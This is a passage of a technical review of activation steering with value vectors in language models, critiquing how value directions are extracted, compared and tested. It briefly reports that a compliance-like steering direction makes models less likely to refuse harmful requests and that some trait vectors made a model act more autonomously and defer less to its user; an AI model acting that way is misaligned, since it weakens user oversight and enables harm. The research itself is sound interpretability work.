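To test the method, Jin and colleagues had GPT-4o write 100 questions for each value that force a choice, such as whether Sarah should spend her bonus on a luxurious vacation or save it for her child's education. For a user study on Llama-2-7b-chat, they sampled ten questions per value. Three people judged whether each answer matched the intended value and whether it was fluent. The table gives the range over the three people:

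| Method | Control success | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.30–0.43 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Contrastive activation addition | 0.47–0.52 | 0.85–0.86 |
| ConVA | 0.79–0.87 | 0.99–1.00 |

Contrastive activation addition, from Rimsky and colleagues, adds a difference in means at a fixed strength. With 100 answers per method, the sampling error for each rate is about 0.05 or less, so chance can't explain the gap between this method and ConVA. The three human raters also agreed closely, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.90 for control success.

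ConVA worked about as well when the prompt told the model to play someone who violates the value. This is less surprising given the strength rule, which applies a larger shift to reach the same target if the hostile prompt lowers an activation's score.

Some of the measured success may come from getting the model to take a side at all. When asked about celebrating traditional holidays, the unsteered model listed pros and cons, whereas the steered one called them a source of joy and connection. GPT-4o judged, yes or no, whether each answer in the full question set was inclined towards the value, so a balanced answer would presumably count as a failure, as would one that opposed the value. The ratings therefore don't show whether the model preferred the opposite value before steering or avoided the question.

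How much ConVA reduces general ability depends almost entirely on the gate. On four MMLU subjects, Llama-2-7b-chat scored 0.476 unsteered, 0.272 with ConVA but no gate, and 0.455 with the full method. The ungated model scored barely above the 0.25 expected from random guessing on four-option questions. The gate protects the score by switching the steering off. If steering did the same harm to every kind of question, a score of 0.455 would mean that the gate left steering on for about a tenth of them, since 0.476 − 0.1 × (0.476 − 0.272) ≈ 0.456. When steering is on, the model may well be as impaired as it is without the gate. This is a concern for questions that involve both a value and difficult reasoning, such as whether to take out a particular mortgage.

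### Opposed and neutral negatives

ConVA's negative examples oppose the value. Researchers could also use neutral ones, and the resulting vector would have a different meaning. Suppose one coordinate records whether a text is about security and another records its attitude, from −1 (opposed) to 1 (supportive):

| Text | About security | Attitude |
|---|---|---|
| Supports security | 1 | 1 |
| Opposes security | 1 | −1 |
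| Neutral | 0 | 0 |

Subtracting the opposed text from the supportive one gives (0, 2), which contains only attitude. Subtracting the neutral text instead gives (1, 1), which contains topic and attitude equally. Steering with (1, 1) would make a model bring up security as well as support it, and a rater might give higher scores for both.

The unexpressed sets of Han and colleagues can contain both kinds of negative. If half of the negatives oppose security and half are neutral, their average is (0.5, −0.5), and the vector is (0.5, 1.5). The mixture probably differs between values. For instance, language models rarely give users answers that oppose benevolence, so the benevolence vector may contain more topic than the power vector.

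Opposed negatives isolate attitude better, but the opposite of one value is often another value. A character who acts against security will tend to take risks and seek novelty, so a security vector made this way may also point away from stimulation. If researchers then find that the security and stimulation vectors point in opposite directions, the opposition may come from the instructions for writing the negatives.

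A researcher who wants to know how the model represents support for security should use opposed negatives. Someone who wants the model to mention safety whenever it is relevant may prefer neutral ones. Extracting the vector with each kind of negative and comparing the results would help show whether it contains both parts.

### Text the model reads and text it writes

ConVA gets its vectors from sentences that GPT-4o wrote and the model under study only reads. Han and colleagues use answers that the model wrote itself. Given the same preceding tokens, a transformer computes the same activations whether it wrote those tokens or a researcher pasted them in. So the difference in who wrote the text can't by itself mean that one method finds how the model recognises a value and the other finds how it expresses one.

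What a value vector represents depends on which texts the model processes and in what context. GPT-4o's sentences mostly describe characters who pursue or reject a value, so a vector extracted from them might represent "this person cares about security". Chat answers mostly give advice, so a vector extracted from those might represent "this reply recommends the safe option". Steering changes activations while the model replies to a user, which is closer to the chat answers. ConVA's success shows that a vector extracted from character descriptions can still affect advice, so the two representations presumably overlap.

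Text that the model writes itself is harder to match, but it can be done. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) had a model answer the same user message under two system prompts. For honesty, both prompts described a failure that the model had supposedly committed and differed only in a closing instruction to report it truthfully or to deflect. However, the activations may also encode the instruction, since attention brings in information from the system prompt at every token.

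### Why a probe and a difference in means disagree

A probe's weight vector and the difference in means can point in different directions even when they are computed from the same texts. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) points out that the difference in means depends only on the centre of each set. A probe uses all the activations to find the direction that best separates the sets.

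Suppose there are two features, each with a variance of 1 within each set and a correlation of 0.9. The sets differ by 1 on the first feature and not at all on the second, so the difference in means is δ = (1, 0). If both sets are normally distributed with the same covariance matrix Σ, the optimal linear classifier points along Σ⁻¹δ, which statisticians know as Fisher's linear discriminant. Here

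Σ = [1, 0.9; 0.9, 1]

with a semicolon between the rows, and Σ⁻¹δ is proportional to (1, −0.9).

The second feature doesn't differ between the sets, but the classifier gives it a large negative weight because it is a good measure of the noise in the first feature. For example, the first feature might rise with both security and the formality of the text, while the second rises only with formality. Subtracting 0.9 times the second feature from the first removes most of the variation due to formality. If the sets are the same size, the first feature alone classifies 69% of examples correctly, and the combination classifies 87%.

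This correction makes the vector worse for steering. A shift of length 1 along (1, −0.9) raises the first feature by 0.74 and lowers the second by 0.67. The model would express the value less than with a shift of the same length along (1, 0), and it would also become much less formal. This example has no confound. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) likewise points out that the weights of logistic regression, the usual way to train a probe, can tilt away from a feature's direction to avoid interference from another feature that varies independently of the label.

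When the contrast set has a confound, the probe can be a better choice than the difference in means. In the earlier example of answers about money, suppose the value itself shifts a separate, uncorrelated coordinate by 1, with a variance of 0.25 within each set. The difference in means gives the value and money equal weight, because both coordinates shift by 1. The money coordinate is 2 for answers about money and 0 for the rest, so its variance is 0.64 in the expressed set and 0.84 in the unexpressed one, or 0.74 on average. When features are uncorrelated, the optimal weight is the shift divided by the variance, which is 4 for the value and about 1.35 for money. The probe therefore gives money about a third of the weight it gives the value. But if every expressed answer concerned money and no other answer did, the money coordinate would hardly vary within each set, and the probe would give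 it an enormous weight. The first security data that GPT-4o wrote was closer to this extreme, so changing the classifier would have helped much less than fixing the data.

### Which direction steers better

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a whole range of directions between the two. They took

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹δ

where I is the identity matrix and λ controls how much the method ignores the covariance. In the example with two features, this gives (1, −0.9/(1 + λ)). At λ = 0 it is the optimal classifier, at λ = 1 it is (1, −0.45), at λ = 10 it is about (1, −0.08), and as λ grows it approaches the difference in means.

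They tested 13 values of λ on three open-weight models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, using truthfulness and sentiment as concepts. For a fair comparison, they adjusted the strength of each direction so that it changed the model's predictions on unrelated sentences by the same amount. For both concepts in all three models, detection worked best when λ was about one or three times the average variance per dimension. Steering worked best at 10 to 316 times that variance, where the direction is much closer to the difference in means. For truthfulness, the best probe had only 21% to 64% of the steering effect of the difference in means.

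Sentiment was a partial exception. The best probe steered about as well as the difference in means, and a direction between the two steered 27% to 56% better. However, the steering tests used different texts from those used to extract the directions. When Sadeghi and Becker matched the texts, the in-between direction's advantage disappeared in two models and shrank in the third, but the best direction for detection still differed from the best one for steering. Neither concept is a Schwartz value, but the reason for the disagreement is general enough that it should apply to values too.

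Han and colleagues ran a simpler test on value vectors. They trained logistic regression probes on the same activations as their differences in means, and the probes detected value expression very well, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of about 0.95. They then steered with both kinds of vector at a strength of 5. These are the average changes in the PVQ score:

| Model | Vectors | Difference in means | Probe |
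|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Intrinsic | +2.41 | +1.72 |
| | Prompted | +2.84 | +1.87 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Intrinsic | +1.45 | +0.88 |
| | Prompted | +1.88 | +1.24 |

The difference in means outperforms the classifier's weights in all of Han and colleagues' comparisons, but vectors of different lengths change the activations by different amounts even with the same coefficient. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) considers pairs of activations that all differ by one constant vector. The difference in means recovers that vector exactly, while a classifier finds a similar direction but a much shorter vector. Unless Han and colleagues rescaled the classifier's weights, some of the gap in their results could be due to length. Sadeghi and Becker's experiment avoids this problem by holding the side effect fixed, and directions near the difference in means still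 do better.

ConVA steers with a probe and beat contrastive activation addition by a wide margin, but the probe may not explain the difference, because ConVA also changed the data, the strength, the gating and the number of layers. The matched data clearly helped, since ConVA did worse on every value without it. The gate only switches steering off, so it can't raise the success rate directly, but it allows a stronger intervention.

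The rule that sets the steering strength probably matters as well. In one example from Jin and colleagues, contrastive activation addition produced misspellings such as "holays" for "holidays", a sign that its fixed push was too large for some tokens. Herbster and colleagues compared fixed and selective steering along the same direction, so their results isolate the effect of the rule. Both approaches largely restored honesty and compassion in models with malicious system prompts. Fixed steering did the most damage to general capabilities and made long conversations more repetitive than steering only the tokens below a threshold did.

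Their probe's direction was also close to the difference in means at every layer and for both traits. This can happen when training strongly penalises large weights, which has much the same effect as a large λ. If ConVA's matched pairs behave similarly, using a probe made little difference. Rerunning ConVA with the difference in means instead of the probe's direction, but the same sentences, layers and target shift along the vector, would show whether the choice mattered.

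## Directions found with and without a value prompt

A contrast set also depends on how researchers get the model to express a value. Han and colleagues extract intrinsic and prompted value vectors from answers to the same user messages. The prompted vectors come from answers given with a system prompt that tells the model to hold the value, and the intrinsic vectors come from answers given without that prompt.

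The system prompts came from five templates. One sets up a role-play with a person for whom the value scores 6 on a scale from 1 to 6. Another gives the model a short profile, such as "You value Stimulation", followed by a definition. A third is a survey question about whether the model prioritises the value, with the answer "Strongly agree" already filled in. GPT-4o-mini varied the definitions to produce 500 prompts in total, and each user message was given one at random.

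The name "intrinsic" is a little misleading. Han and colleagues describe intrinsic expression as reflecting values the model learned during training, but a user's message can also prompt the model to express a value, as the question about a higher salary did for achievement. Nor does an intrinsic vector measure how much the model favours a value, since the method produces one for power as long as some answers express power, even if the model nearly always recommends something else.

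The vector found with a value prompt probably differs from the one found without it. Under a value prompt, an answer that expresses the value also follows the prompt, while an answer that doesn't express it usually fails to follow the prompt or had no room to. Following the prompt is therefore a confound, and the vector will contain much of the activation shift that accompanies obeying a system prompt.

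The prompt also names and defines the value, so answers that follow it may repeat its words. But the prompt could also weaken the link between value and topic. Without a prompt, tradition probably comes up mostly when users ask about things like festivals and old cities, while a model told to value tradition can bring it into an answer about laptops.

### Subtracting the overlap

On Qwen2.5-7B, the intrinsic and prompted vectors for the same value have a positive cosine similarity. This is unlikely to be chance, since two random directions in the model's 3,584 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√3584, or 0.017. To find out what each vector contains beyond the other, Han and colleagues subtract its projection onto the other. If i is the intrinsic vector and p the prompted one, the intrinsic remainder is

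i⊥ = i − [(i·p)/(p·p)] p

and swapping i and p gives the prompted remainder, p⊥.

For example, let i = (1, 0) and p = (0.6, 0.8), so both have length 1 and their cosine is 0.6. Then

i⊥ = (1, 0) − 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.64, −0.48)

p⊥ = (0.6, 0.8) − 0.6 × (1, 0) = (0, 0.8)

Both remainders have length 0.8, so each vector keeps 80% of its length even though the two originals are fairly similar. The cosine between the remainders is −0.6. In general, if the original vectors have cosine c, the remainders have cosine −c, so very similar vectors leave remainders that point in nearly opposite directions.

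Han and colleagues steered with the remainders and measured the change in the PVQ score, both on the usual six-point questionnaire and in a free-form version that GPT-4o scored from 0 to 10. The table gives the averages over ten values and five languages at α = 4:

| Model | Format | Intrinsic remainder | Prompted remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Questionnaire | +0.47 | +1.62 |
| | Free-form | +0.48 | +0.52 |
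| Llama-3.1-8B | Questionnaire | +0.28 | +1.41 |
| | Free-form | +0.01 | +0.73 |

On the questionnaire, Qwen's prompted remainder keeps 73% of the whole vector's effect, while the intrinsic remainder keeps 27%. Han and colleagues conclude that prompted vectors contain additional information, which probably explains why they steer more strongly. But in Qwen's free-form answers, each remainder keeps about half of the effect.

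Part of the gap on the questionnaire follows from the subtraction itself. Suppose that steering effects add up, and that the two vectors are equally long and have cosine c. If the whole vectors raise the score by E(i) and E(p), then the remainders raise it by

E(i⊥) = E(i) − c·E(p)

E(p⊥) = E(p) − c·E(i)

The difference between these is (1 + c) times the difference between E(p) and E(i), so subtracting the overlap magnifies any advantage the whole prompted vector had. On the questionnaire, the whole vectors gave +1.74 and +2.21, a difference of 0.47, so the remainders should differ by between 0.47 and 0.94, but they differ by 1.15. In the free-form answers, the whole vectors gave +0.98 and +1.04. With c = 0.5, the remainders should be +0.46 and +0.55, which is very close to the results in the table.

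This crude model suggests that the prompted vectors contain something that helps particularly on the questionnaire. Unequal vector lengths could explain the result in one format but not in both, because both formats use the same vectors. The prompted vectors could contain a tendency to agree. Two of the five templates resemble a questionnaire, with a top score or a "Strongly agree", and general agreement would raise the uncentred PVQ scores. Leaving out those two templates would be an easy way to check this.

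The Korean questionnaire also strongly affects the averages. On that questionnaire, the intrinsic remainder lowered Qwen's score by 0.58 and the prompted remainder raised it by 1.96. Without Korean, the average is +0.74 for the intrinsic remainder and +1.54 for the prompted one, so the gap shrinks by about a third.

Agreement with questionnaire items can't explain the Llama results, because the prompted remainder also does much better in free-form answers. Prompted vectors seem able to steer without the direction they share with intrinsic ones. Whether intrinsic vectors can steer much without it depends on the model and the test.

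### Diversity and vocabulary

Han and colleagues describe a trade-off in which prompted vectors steer more strongly but intrinsic vectors produce more diverse text. They measured the diversity of Qwen2.5-7B's steered answers to dilemmas written by GPT-4o. One measure, Distinct-3, divides the number of different three-token sequences in the answers by the total number, so repetitive text scores low.

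| Vector | Distinct-3 | Adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | 0.654 | 0.552 |
| Prompted | 0.619 | 0.547 |
| Intrinsic remainder | 0.713 | 0.627 |
| Prompted remainder | 0.343 | 0.312 |

The difference between the whole vectors nearly disappears after adjusting for length. At a lower sampling temperature of 0.3, the prompted vectors score slightly higher on the adjusted measure (0.645 against 0.641). The gap is larger on other models, but those scores are not adjusted for length. On Qwen3-14B, for example, Distinct-3 was 0.671 with intrinsic vectors and 0.537 with prompted ones.

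The remainders differ much more, but the very low score of the prompted remainder may be specific to Qwen2.5-7B. On Llama-3.1-8B, the prompted remainder scored 0.657, slightly below the intrinsic remainder's 0.687.

Some of the difference was already present in the text the vectors came from. Without steering, Qwen's answers had a Distinct-3 of 0.759 with a value prompt and 0.792 without one, and their average lengths were almost the same.

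To test whether the wording of the prompts caused this narrowing, Han and colleagues rewrote PVQ items as instructions that describe behaviour without naming the value. For achievement, the new prompt describes someone who seeks out difficult tasks and sets demanding objectives. Distinct-3 was 0.531 for vectors from the original prompts, 0.626 for vectors from the new ones and 0.637 for intrinsic vectors. The new prompts closed about 90% of the gap, so on this measure most of the narrowing came from the wording. Han and colleagues, however, call this a slight recovery and conclude that the narrowing is a fundamental property of steering based on instructions.

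The vocabulary that the vectors promote fits Han and colleagues' conclusion better. They decoded each vector as if it were a final activation and measured how widely it spread probability over tokens, using normalised entropy (higher means a wider spread). Entropy averaged 0.313 for intrinsic vectors, 0.141 for vectors from the original prompts and only 0.159 for those from the new prompts.

For achievement, the prompted vector promotes "success", "excellence" and "goals", while the intrinsic vector promotes "target", "data" and "development". The top tokens for the prompted security remainder are almost all forms of "security" and "safety" in English and Chinese. About 20% of the top tokens for the prompted remainders are not English, compared with 2% for the intrinsic ones, so the prompted remainders seem to concentrate on the value's name in other languages too.

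Han and colleagues interpret the broader vocabulary of the intrinsic vectors as a richer way to express values. The broader vocabulary could also mean that these vectors contain less of the value. The top tokens of the intrinsic remainder for universalism include "and", "various", "specific" and "research", which have little to do with tolerance. A random direction would probably promote a wide range of unrelated tokens too, so a comparison with random directions would show how much of the entropy is noise.

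Other intrinsic remainders look like topics. The one for tradition promotes "famous", "tourist", "romantic" and "picturesque", and the one for power promotes "Business", "Industry" and "Market". One would expect these words if users mostly brought up tradition when planning holidays and power when running companies. If so, the intrinsic remainder contains some of the topic confound that a value prompt weakens, and the answers vary partly because people ask about different things.

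### What the prompted vectors have in common

Subtracting the intrinsic vector from the prompted one gives a difference vector for each of the ten values. Han and colleagues found that these differences had an average pairwise cosine of 0.476, and that their mean direction accounted for 48% to 68% of the variance between them. This overlap suggests that prompting does more than strengthen each value separately, which should produce differences with little in common.

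These figures are consistent with each other. The mean of ten vectors of length 1 has a squared length of

(10 + 90 × 0.476)/100 ≈ 0.53

because 10 of the 100 pairwise products are a vector with itself and the other 90 average 0.476. At least 53% of the vectors' squared length then lies along the mean direction. About half of what a value prompt adds to the vector is therefore the same whether the prompt asks for hedonism or conformity.

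Han and colleagues suggest that the common direction represents compliance with the system prompt, which is what the confound described above would produce. They tested this by steering with the mean direction on tasks unrelated to the ten values.

In one task, the model had to translate an English sentence that mentioned a person of unspecified gender into Spanish or French, and was told whether to make that person a woman or a man. Applying the direction at a strength of 8 raised the share of translations with the requested gender from 40% to 45% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 46% to 52% on Llama-3.1-8B. The direction also makes models less likely to refuse harmful requests.

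Results on IFEval, a benchmark of simple checkable instructions such as including a keyword or writing in a given format, are less favourable. At the same strength, accuracy rose from 28.5% to 30.4% on Qwen2.5-7B but fell from 30.3% to 14.6% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 20.9% to 9.6% on Qwen2.5-1.5B. Han and colleagues explain that steering can't give a model abilities it lacks. That would explain a lack of improvement, but not why Llama lost about half of its existing accuracy. The steering may have generally damaged the model, or the direction may represent something narrower than compliance, such as a readiness to adopt the attitude a prompt asks for.

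The subtraction also can't show whether the common direction comes from the prompted vectors or the intrinsic ones. If every intrinsic vector contained a component that the prompted vectors lacked, such as a tendency to discuss practical options, the negative of that component would appear in all ten differences. Measuring the similarity among the ten intrinsic vectors, and separately among the prompted ones, would help settle this.

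*Who is In Charge?* (2025) reports similar problems with vectors designed to make a model favour system instructions over conflicting user instructions. In case studies, the vectors seemed to strengthen instruction following regardless of who gave the instruction, although their overall effects also somewhat resembled those of random perturbations.

*Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) reports an even clearer case with five vectors for traits such as persistence and tool use. All five mainly made the model act more autonomously and defer less to the user. The persistence vector changed the measure of autonomy by 1.29 standard deviations and the measure of persistence by only 0.52, so a test of persistence alone would have made the vector look successful and missed its larger effect.

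### Vectors from role-play prompts

Researchers often extract vectors for character traits from answers to role-play prompts, but they usually use a different design from Han and colleagues. For each of 53 traits, *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) compares answers given under an instruction to show the trait with answers given under a negative version of that instruction. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) does the same with five pairs of opposed instructions and 40 neutral questions per trait. Another model then scores each answer for the trait from 0 to 100, and the researchers keep only pairs of answers that score at least 50 points apart.

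When the positive and negative answers come from opposed instructions, both have followed a prompt, so compliance should mostly cancel in the subtraction. Compliance remains in the prompted vectors of Han and colleagues, where both sets of answers come from prompts in favour of the value. Even with opposed instructions, the words of the instructions don't cancel, because only one side tells the model to be generous, for example.

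There is some evidence that vectors of this kind share more with prompted value vectors than just the trait. Han and colleagues compared their vectors with persona vectors for altruism and forgiveness that Chen and colleagues had extracted in 2025 from persona prompts:

| Value vector | Cosine with altruism | Cosine with forgiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic benevolence | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| Prompted benevolence | 0.42 | 0.39 |
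| Intrinsic power | 0.03 | −0.21 |
| Prompted power | 0.23 | 0.09 |

The benevolence vector is closer to altruism and forgiveness than the power vector is, as expected. But extracting the power vector with a prompt raises its similarity to altruism by 0.20 and to forgiveness by 0.30. A prompt to value power shouldn't bring the vector closer to forgiveness, so this increase probably comes from prompting itself, perhaps from the emphatic way models write when they play a character.

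A vector extracted from role-play prompts may still be useful for steering, where it hardly matters if some of the effect comes from a general tendency to follow instructions. It is weaker evidence of how the model represents the value when the prompt doesn't ask for it. A study that uses the vector as such evidence should at least compare it with an intrinsic vector and check whether it changes how the model follows unrelated instructions.

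### "Shared" and "unique" axes

The remainders show what one vector contains beyond the other, but they don't define a common direction. To find one, Han and colleagues apply singular value decomposition to a matrix whose columns are the two vectors, i and p. The first axis is the unit vector u that maximizes (i·u)² + (p·u)², and the second is perpendicular to it in the plane of the two vectors. Each axis's singular value is the square root of that sum for the axis.

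For two vectors of length 1 with cosine c, the singular values are √(1 + c) and √(1 − c). In the earlier example, where c = 0.6, they are 1.265 and 0.632. The first axis lies halfway between the vectors, at about (0.894, 0.447). The second runs along their difference, at about (0.447, −0.894). The components of each vector are

| Vector | Along the first axis | Along the second axis |
|---|---|---|
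| Intrinsic, (1, 0) | 0.894 | 0.447 |
| Prompted, (0.6, 0.8) | 0.894 | −0.447 |

Han and colleagues call the first axis "shared". They call the second "intrinsic-unique" when it points towards i − p and "prompted-unique" when it points the other way.

The two "unique" axes therefore lie on the same line and point in opposite directions. Both vectors have a component along this line, and the prompted vector's component along the "intrinsic-unique" axis is −0.447. Steering towards one axis is the same operation as steering away from the other, so if steering towards the intrinsic-unique axis makes text more varied, steering away from the prompted-unique axis does too. "Contrast axis" would be a clearer name for this line.

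The "shared" label can also be misleading, because the decomposition returns a first axis even when the vectors share nothing. For example, if i = (2, 0) and p = (0, 1), which are at right angles, the first axis is (1, 0), the direction of the longer vector. The "intrinsic-unique" axis is (0, −1), although the intrinsic vector has no component along it.

Unequal lengths can distort the result for similar vectors too. If the cosine is 0.6 and the prompted vector is three times as long as the intrinsic one, the first axis has a cosine of nearly 1 with the prompted vector but only 0.64 with the intrinsic one. Rescaling both vectors to length 1 would prevent this as long as their cosine is positive.

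The shared axes on Qwen2.5-7B are probably not an artefact of this kind, since the vectors for the same value point in similar directions, and the ten shared axes partly reproduce Schwartz's circle while the contrast axes don't. But the shared axes can still contain confounds from the questions, because intrinsic and prompted answers respond to the same user messages. If questions about insurance tend to produce the security label with and without a value prompt, the shared axis for security will also partly represent insurance.

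### Value neurons

Many parts of the model help produce the residual stream state that a value vector describes. To locate some of them, Han and colleagues look for "value neurons", which are MLP units whose output vectors lie partly in the plane spanned by the intrinsic and prompted vectors. They score each unit by the length of its output vector's projection onto that plane and keep the highest-scoring 15%.

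This relative cut-off always selects 15% of the units, even if none is related to the value. If the output vectors were random directions of equal length in 3,584 dimensions, a unit would need only about 0.1% of its squared length in the plane to make the top 15%. The score also favours units with long output vectors. A value neuron may therefore write mostly in directions unrelated to the value.

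The next step is to classify the selected units by the direction of their projections. A unit is "shared" if its projection lies within 30° of the shared axis, "intrinsic-unique" if within 30° of one end of the contrast line, and "prompted-unique" if within 30° of the other end. Each class covers 60°, so a projection in a random direction has a 16.7% chance of falling into it. Half of all random projections would fall into no class, including those that point in the opposite direction from the shared axis.

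Shared units outnumbered each of the other classes at every combination of cut-offs that Han and colleagues tried, and there were more of them than would be expected from random directions. But a trained model's output vectors aren't spread evenly over all directions, and many units may write along directions in which activations vary a lot. Running the procedure on a pair of vectors for something other than a value, such as formality, would give a fairer baseline than random directions.

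To test what the units do, Han and colleagues multiplied their activations by 7 on Qwen2.5-7B and by 2 on Llama-3.1-8B. These are the changes in the PVQ questionnaire score:

| Units | Qwen, English | Qwen, five languages | Llama, English | Llama, five languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | +1.28 | +1.44 | +1.07 | +0.72 |
| Intrinsic-unique | +0.03 | +0.39 | +0.43 | +0.47 |
| Prompted-unique | +0.66 | +0.86 | +0.59 | +0.64 |

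The shared units have the largest effect on both models, as expected if they carry the value itself. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, however, all three classes raised the English score by similar amounts (0.34 to 0.39) and lowered the average over five languages. The shared units may also have more effect simply because there are more of them. Amplifying equal numbers of units from each class, and the same number of randomly chosen units, would make the comparison more informative.

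Both kinds of unique unit raise the score, which is odd because by definition they write in opposite directions along the contrast line. This may be because a projection 30° from this line can still have half its length along the shared axis, or because the relevant part of the output lies outside the plane. In either case, a unit's class is a poor predictor of its effect on the score.

To find out what the units respond to, Han and colleagues also ran the models on 50,000 short excerpts of web text, took the ten excerpts that activated each unit most, and had GPT-4o-mini describe what these had in common. Some descriptions fit the unit's value well. A shared unit for tradition responds to spiritual and religious practices, and one for hedonism responds to food preparation. Other descriptions don't fit. An intrinsic-unique unit for tradition responds to the word "standard", and a shared unit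 for achievement in Llama responds to Scorpion, a character from the *Mortal Kombat* games.

The poor matches are much more common. On Qwen2.5-7B, only 8.7% of the units received an explanation related to values when Han and colleagues selected the top 1% by score, and 5.0% did when they selected the top 30%. The higher share under the stricter cut-off suggests that the score picks up something relevant, but it is hard to know how much without the share for randomly chosen units. The three shared units they list for conformity are also the three they list for power, so these units can't explain what distinguishes the two values.

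Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding How Value Neurons Shape the Generation of Specified Values in LLMs*, start from behaviour instead of from a vector. They argue that datasets of yes-or-no judgements show whether a model understands values, but not which ones it tends to express, so they built a dataset, ValueInsight, to make the model generate answers in line with a particular value. They then look for the neurons associated with each value and manipulate them. They report that this changes the model's value orientation, and conclude that the relationship between the neurons and the values is causal.

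Generated answers are closer to value expression than judgements about values are. But Han and colleagues classify this work as a study of prompted values, and their results suggest that neurons found this way could include some that mainly help the model follow a value prompt. Manipulating those neurons could change the values a model expresses without showing where it represents any particular value. One sign of this problem would be that the neurons for one value also strengthened unrelated role-play.

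*Following the Whispers of Values* (2025) selects neurons by how often they fire for each of 12 values. The researchers feed the model stories, choices and reasons associated with each value and record how often each neuron is active. They scale each neuron's frequencies to add up to 1 and compute the entropy, −Σ p ln p. They treat neurons with low entropy as specific to a value. The entropy is 0 if a neuron fires for only one value and ln 12, or about 2.48, if it fires equally often for all 12.

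This measure depends on what activates a neuron, while the projection score depends on what the neuron adds to the residual stream, so the two can disagree. For example, a neuron that fires only in stories about locked doors would count as specific to security even if its output were unrelated to the security vector.

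## What steering with value vectors shows

The most direct test of a value vector is to add it to the residual stream and see whether the model expresses the value more. Han and colleagues did this with two versions of the PVQ, a set of dilemmas, a benchmark built from real conversations, and text adventure games. On Qwen2.5-7B, the vectors had the intended effect in all five tests. But some of these results are more open to other explanations than others, especially those from the PVQ.

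### Scores on the PVQ

These are the average changes over ten values for Qwen2.5-7B at α = 4, on the six-point questionnaire and on the free-form version that GPT-4o scores from 0 to 10:

| Language | Questionnaire, intrinsic | Questionnaire, prompted | Free-form, intrinsic | Free-form, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | +1.86 | +2.44 | +1.03 | +1.12 |
| Chinese | +1.37 | +1.49 | +0.85 | +0.80 |
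| Spanish | +2.13 | +2.71 | +1.01 | +1.23 |
| French | +2.05 | +2.46 | +1.06 | +1.27 |
| Korean | +1.29 | +1.95 | +0.93 | +0.78 |
| Average | +1.74 | +2.21 | +0.98 | +1.04 |

In a separate comparison at a steering strength of 5, the intrinsic vectors raised the average questionnaire score from 2.92 to 5.35 out of 6, and the prompted vectors raised it to 5.76, so with either set of vectors the model was giving one of the top answers to most items about the target value.

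The free-form gains are much smaller relative to the scale. A gain of 1.74 is 35% of the range from 1 to 6, while a gain of 0.98 is 10% of the range from 0 to 10. GPT-4o may rarely give scores near the ends of its scale, or the unsteered answers may already have scored fairly high. Another possible explanation is that the vectors affect which option the model picks from a list more than what it writes.

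Four other models gained less on the questionnaire. With intrinsic vectors, the average gain ranged from 0.66 for Qwen2.5-32B to 1.12 for Qwen3-14B. With prompted vectors, it ranged from 0.87 for Qwen3-8B to 1.81 for Gemma2-9B.

All of these vectors came from English answers, but on Qwen2.5-7B the intrinsic vectors still raised scores by an average of 1.71 points in the other four languages, compared with 1.86 in English. This is good evidence that they do more than promote particular English words such as "safety", but weaker evidence that they represent values, because many confounds would also work across languages. For example, a vector for insurance, or for agreeing with whatever the question describes, would presumably also raise scores in Spanish.

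### When the questionnaire and the text disagree

On Llama-3.1-8B, the two versions of the PVQ sometimes move in opposite directions. At α = 4, the questionnaire score fell in four of the ten combinations of language and vector type, and the free-form score rose in all four:

| Language and vector | Questionnaire | Free-form |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese, intrinsic | −0.29 | +0.35 |
| Chinese, prompted | −1.71 | +0.52 |
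| Korean, intrinsic | −0.59 | +0.48 |
| Korean, prompted | −1.10 | +0.73 |

GPT-4o rated the model's text as expressing the value more, but the model picked answers that expressed it less. Strong steering most likely disrupted how the model answers multiple-choice items in these languages. If disruption can lower a questionnaire score by 1.7 points, it could presumably also raise one.

Qwen2.5-1.5B is an even clearer case. On the Korean questionnaire at α = 2, the intrinsic vectors lowered the score by 1.61 and the prompted vectors by 1.59. Subtracting the overlap between the two left remainders that lowered it by 1.42 and 1.38. Amplifying the three classes of value neuron lowered it by 1.59, 1.58 and 1.40. These seven interventions should differ in content but had almost the same effect, so the fall probably has little to do with values. Perhaps the unsteered model tended to pick high answers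 in Korean, and any large enough disturbance disrupted that tendency.

Steering with a random vector of the same length would show how much of a change comes from disturbing the residual stream alone. Han and colleagues compare the geometry of their vectors with that of random directions, but they report no steering results for random vectors.

### Agreement with every portrait

Every item in the PVQ describes a person who holds some value, so a model that simply became more agreeable would score higher on all ten values. Scores for the other nine values would show whether this happened, but Han and colleagues report only the target value's score.

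The missing scores could make a large difference. Suppose each value has the same number of items, steering raises the target value's score by t, and it raises the others by o on average. Subtracting the average over all items, as GESIS recommends for people, leaves a gain of

t − (t + 9o)/10 = 0.9(t − o)

With t = 1.74, the centred gain is 1.57 if the other values stay the same and only 0.22 if they rise by 1.5. The published averages are compatible with both cases.

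The prompted vectors are more likely to cause such a rise because some of their prompts use questionnaire-like templates, but tuning on the raw PVQ score could have favoured agreement for either kind of vector.

Han and colleagues also found that steering helps less when the unsteered score is already high. Across models and values, the correlation between the unsteered score and the gain was −0.66 for intrinsic vectors and −0.74 for prompted ones. They attribute this to a ceiling effect, since a model that already scores 5.5 for benevolence can gain at most half a point.

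A ceiling surely explains some of this, but the correlation between the unsteered score and the gain is weak evidence for it. The gain is the steered score minus the unsteered score, so the unsteered score appears in both quantities. If the steered and unsteered scores were unrelated and had equal variance, the correlation would be −1/√2, or about −0.71. The reported figures are therefore what we would expect if steering replaced the model's usual answers with unrelated ones.

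### Dilemmas

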